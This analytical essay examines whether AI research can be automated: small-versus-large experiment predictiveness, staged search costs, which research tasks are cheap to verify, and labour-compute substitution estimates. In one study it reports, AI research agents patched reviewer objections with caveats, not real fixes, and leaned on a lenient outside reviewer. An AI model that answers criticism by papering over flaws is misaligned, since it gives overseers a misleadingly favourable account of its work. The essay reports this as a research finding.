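The paper's main example supports a weaker claim. The Transformer already beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 in the small experiments, so a search on small models would have kept it, though the search would have underestimated its benefit. A small search could more easily have missed the better rule for balancing model size and data, because the two rules were almost tied at small sizes. A series of experiments reaching larger sizes would have been enough to reveal the difference. The historical record also omits ideas that researchers rejected after small tests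 and never tried again, so nobody knows how many good ones they lost.

Small experiments seem to predict the benefit of ordinary improvements well. The scaling curves of a modern Transformer and one without four later improvements had nearly the same slope, so the benefit measured on a small model should be about right for a large one. Predicting the combined effect of several changes from separate tests is less reliable. Multiplying the individual gains from the LSTM onward predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Even if a thousand researchers each test one change, someone still has to test the changes together.

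Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers how AI research would progress with a fixed amount of compute. Past progress without larger training runs was slower than the usual estimates imply, which suggests that future progress under a fixed limit would be slower too. But if the limit were much higher than past compute levels, there might be many ideas left that nobody could have tested before. Forethought also argues that large runs make good ideas easier to recognise, so even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale.

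### A three-stage search

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas. A small run costs $100, a medium one $10,000 and a full-size one $10 million. The laboratory tests every idea at small size, the top 20 at medium size, and the best of those at full size. The three stages cost $100,000, $200,000 and $10 million, or $10.3 million in total. Testing every idea at full size would cost $10 billion.

The chance of keeping the best idea depends on how well rankings from smaller runs match those at full size. If quality and scores are normally distributed, and small runs rank 80% of pairs correctly, as in *DataDecide*, their scores have a correlation of about 0.81 with full-size results. The table also assumes that medium runs rank 90% of pairs correctly, that their errors are independent of the small runs' errors, and that the medium result alone decides the winner. The figures are approximate.

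| Pairs that small runs rank correctly | Best idea reaches the top 20 | Best idea gets the full-size run | Shortlist needed to include it 90% of the time | Total cost with that shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 53% | 6 | $10.2 million |
| 80% | 81% | 51% | 36 | $10.5 million |
| 70% | 43% | 33% | 200 | $12.1 million |
| 60% | 13% | 12% | 590 | $16.0 million |

Raising the small runs' accuracy from 80% to 90% hardly changes the final result, because the medium runs then cause most of the mistakes. Below 80%, the best idea often fails to reach the medium stage. The laboratory can compensate by using a longer shortlist, and even at 60% the whole search uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed for 1,000 full-size runs. Missing the best idea may not matter much, since the second best of 1,000 is about 0.3 standard deviations behind on average.

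The first stage can become expensive in other ways. If each idea needs 20 small runs to find good settings, the stage costs $2 million instead of $100,000. If thousands of AI researchers produce 100,000 ideas instead of 1,000, even one small run per idea costs $10 million in total, as much as the full-size run.

The table is based on random errors, so it does not cover an idea that helps only large models. If such an idea scores one standard deviation below average in small runs, the shortlist would have to include about 840 of the 1,000 ideas to reach it, and repeating the small runs would only confirm its low rank. Testing every idea at $10, $100 and $1,000 might show that this one improves unusually fast with size, but it would raise the cost of the first stage from $100,000 to $1.1 million. A less expensive option is to reserve a few medium runs for ideas that researchers have reason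 to expect will work better at scale, even if they score poorly on small models.

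## How much of AI research can be checked cheaply

Nobody has measured how much of AI research can be checked cheaply and reliably. The evidence consists of lists of research tasks, a few experiments with AI agents, and figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

The share of AI research that is easy to check matters because the work AI can't speed up limits the pace of the whole. Suppose a project is a fixed series of tasks, and AI makes every task that is easy to check instantaneous. If those tasks took a quarter of the time, the project now runs 1.33 times as fast. If they took half, it runs twice as fast, and if they took 90%, ten times as fast. Running more copies of the AI can't raise these limits. But the calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, and they might switch to work that suits AI better.

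### Greenblatt's easy-to-check tasks

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed account of which AI research is easy to check in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research. He describes a class of software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and a narrower class that also needs few ideas that aren't already on the internet.

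AI agents do very well on the narrower class of tasks because they can write a set of tests and then spend a long time improving their program against it. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, and the agent corrects it. Several agents can write separate tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding does less damage. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, the best public models had an even chance of completing tasks of this kind that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. These tasks are about 20 times as long as the ones the models completed half the time in METR's standard test. He had expected them to be about four times as long.

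He thinks AI does much better when the agent can check its own work than when only its developers can, for example with an answer key kept for training. The further drop in performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems smaller. In parallel search, a check that developers can use only in training doesn't help an agent choose among its candidates later.

Greenblatt thinks "not that much" of current AI research falls in the narrower class, though he is unsure of the share. He includes:

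- writing a fast version of an experiment or model design from a precise description, because the agent can compare its output at small scale with that of a slow version known to be correct;
- building well-specified internal tools;
- some experiments with prompts, or with the software that organises an agent's work, if a good, cheap benchmark exists;
- optimising some applications of AI.

He is unsure about collecting and processing data, and about building the environments in which companies train models by trial and reward. It isn't easy to tell whether such an environment is sound, and nobody knows how much harm many flawed ones would do.

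He leaves out much of the work of speeding up full-scale training runs, because checking that a change is correct and efficient takes expensive experiments. Some of these changes also affect what the model learns. For example, letting different parts of a training run get further out of step saves time but may make the model worse. Most other machine-learning research needs either expensive tests or judgement in choosing an idea, designing the experiment and interpreting the result.

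Greenblatt also tried his own system of agents on several tasks. On two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On a hard AI research task that was also cheap to check, they made as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They chose ideas badly, spent most of their time on small adjustments, and often waited for runs to finish. Progress was bound to be slow because other people had already optimised what he asked the agents to improve. The results are hard to assess because he doesn't identify the tasks, but they suggest that a cheap check isn't enough when good ideas are scarce.

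### Sorting tasks from Epoch AI's list

Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Its tasks are too broad to describe AI research well, such as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human help.

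These ratings measure how far AI has automated each task, not how easy its results are to check. The table sorts some of the tasks by how their results can be checked. This sorting is a rough judgement and does not come from Epoch AI.

| Task | Price of a check | Reliability of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Low: tests run in minutes | High with a precise description or a correct slow version, lower otherwise |
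| Keeping a cluster of chips working | Low: software counts faults and idle chips | High for common faults, low for rare ones |
| Keeping a public AI service running | Low: software measures speed and errors all day | High for common faults, low for rare ones |
| Correcting a problem in a training run | Low for a crash, high for a slow decline | Uncertain without a second run for comparison |
| Writing a summary of findings | An expert's time | Good for facts, poor for what deserves emphasis |
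| Deciding whether to scale up a training recipe | A large training run | Good for the chosen recipe, but the rejected ones remain untested |
| Choosing the next experiment | The experiment, and perhaps several later ones | Low: a sensible choice can give a useless result |

Counting the rows with cheap checks would not give the share of AI research that is cheap to check, because tasks take very different amounts of time and compute, and some depend on others. An agent's code can pass every test even if the experiments it runs were not worth running. Epoch AI also points out that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble current human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

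### Expensive checks and missing standards

A task can be hard to check because the check is expensive or because people don't agree on what a good result is. Finding out whether a new training method improves a very large model is expensive, but researchers agree on what would settle the question. They have no agreed test for whether a line of research deserves a year's work, and spending more money would not produce one.

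If a check is merely expensive, a laboratory can buy more chips, wait for compute to get cheaper, or look for a small experiment that predicts the large one. If there is no agreed standard for judging a result, the laboratory has to rely on people's opinions or on a model trained to imitate them.

Expert opinions of research are noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. If that half were random error, only half of the top-scoring paper's lead over the average would be real.

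Judging a research idea before anyone has tried it is harder still. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) had experts compare research ideas written by AI with ideas written by people, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI's ideas rated highly. When researchers carried out ideas of both kinds in a follow-up study, the ratings of the AI's ideas fell more than those of the human ideas. Reading a proposal is quick, but here it favoured ideas that worked out less well than they sounded. A laboratory that filtered a hundred thousand AI ideas this way would probably select many with the same problem.

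### Two open-ended research projects

The agents at Anthropic that searched for better training and alignment methods had automatic scores to work with. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do without such scores. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate traits of its personality. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data.

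For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional credit for renting GPUs. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

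Reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the detector project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though the papers still scored too low to publish in the agents' own reviews.

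Those reviews came from a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

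An AI reviewer that can recognise bad research would be very useful in a large search. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The experiment suggests the reviewer seldom accepts bad papers, but provides no evidence about how often it accepts good ones.

Without a trusted AI reviewer, a larger search would soon run out of expert reviewers. A thousand such agents would cost up to $3 million in model use. If an expert needed two days to review each agent's paper, the reviews would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years for one person.

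Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. When they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

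A rejection can also hide progress, as pass/fail grades did when 12 models tried to reproduce the debate experiment in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. In pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the same model without extended reasoning wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the reviewers. So better models may already be getting closer to an acceptable paper.

### The case that extra copies would add little

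If the cost of experiments and a shortage of good judgement limit AI research, copies of an AI researcher can produce more proposals without much more progress. The NeurIPS experiment supports the claim that judgement is a limit. Whether experiments are also a limit depends on whether research labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a firm with σ = 1 will use twice as much compute per researcher, and a firm with σ = 0 will not change the ratio.

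The table shows how total research effort in their model changes when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

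When σ is below 1, compute caps progress, however many researchers there are. Even when σ is above 1, some of the extra effort may be wasted because researchers repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this duplication with an exponent λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. σ was 2.58 in the version where research effort depends on total research compute, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. It was −0.10 in the version where research effort depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable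 from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at their size became more expensive. The first version better describes a company that can learn what it needs from small experiments, and the second better describes one that has to test its ideas near full size.

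The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The true ratio may also be far higher than a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

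Improvements that take few resources to check may also run into limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. Suppose two necessary parts of a system each use half of its compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The system then needs 50.5% of its original compute, so it is about twice as efficient overall, and further work on that part will hardly matter. Some improvements also have a maximum. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip. Progress might therefore speed up for a while and then stall.

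### The case that cheap experiments could be enough

The best reply is that researchers would change their mix of tasks if some tasks took almost no time or money. Greenblatt imagines AI systems that complete easily checked software tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but are no better than current systems at anything else. He thinks AI research would still speed up enormously, probably by a very different route from today's. One possibility is running vast numbers of very small experiments.

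How much a laboratory gains from running more cheap experiments depends on how well they can replace expensive ones. Suppose it makes ten units of progress a month from expensive experiments and one from cheap ones. If it runs 1,000 times as many cheap experiments and each is as useful as before, its monthly progress rises from 11 units to 1,010, or about 92 times as much. If progress from cheap experiments grows only with the square root of their number, the total rises to about 42 units, nearly four times as much. If every improvement from a cheap experiment needs an expensive one to confirm it, progress hardly rises.

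Small experiments could also become better guides to large ones. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. They note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for explosive progress, because compute would still become the limit later. To avoid that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They would probably also need a way to recognise ideas that help only large models.

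Better judgement would reduce the need for experiments. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems able to use expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts would speed up research massively, but he expects that to take at least several years. But as he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement could still help a lot if people supplied some of the ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was evaluating its own model, but if the comparison is right, AI judgement is improving.

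Laboratories can also build new verifiers, which would make some hard-to-check tasks easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design better training environments, which would supply more data for improving models after their initial training. Success on easily checked tasks might also help with all the others. For example, a system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a much more efficient way of learning.

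### Figures from the companies

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. It also doesn't measure how much of the work is quick to check, because a supervisor may spend hours checking Claude's work. Even if that 26% took no time, a fixed mix of tasks would get done only 1.35 times as fast.

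Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at 1 because each roughly triples every year;
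- the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the index;
- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, so the estimate implies a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a ninefold increase in productivity. The researchers think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they stress that the data and the model are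 both very uncertain.

Companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.
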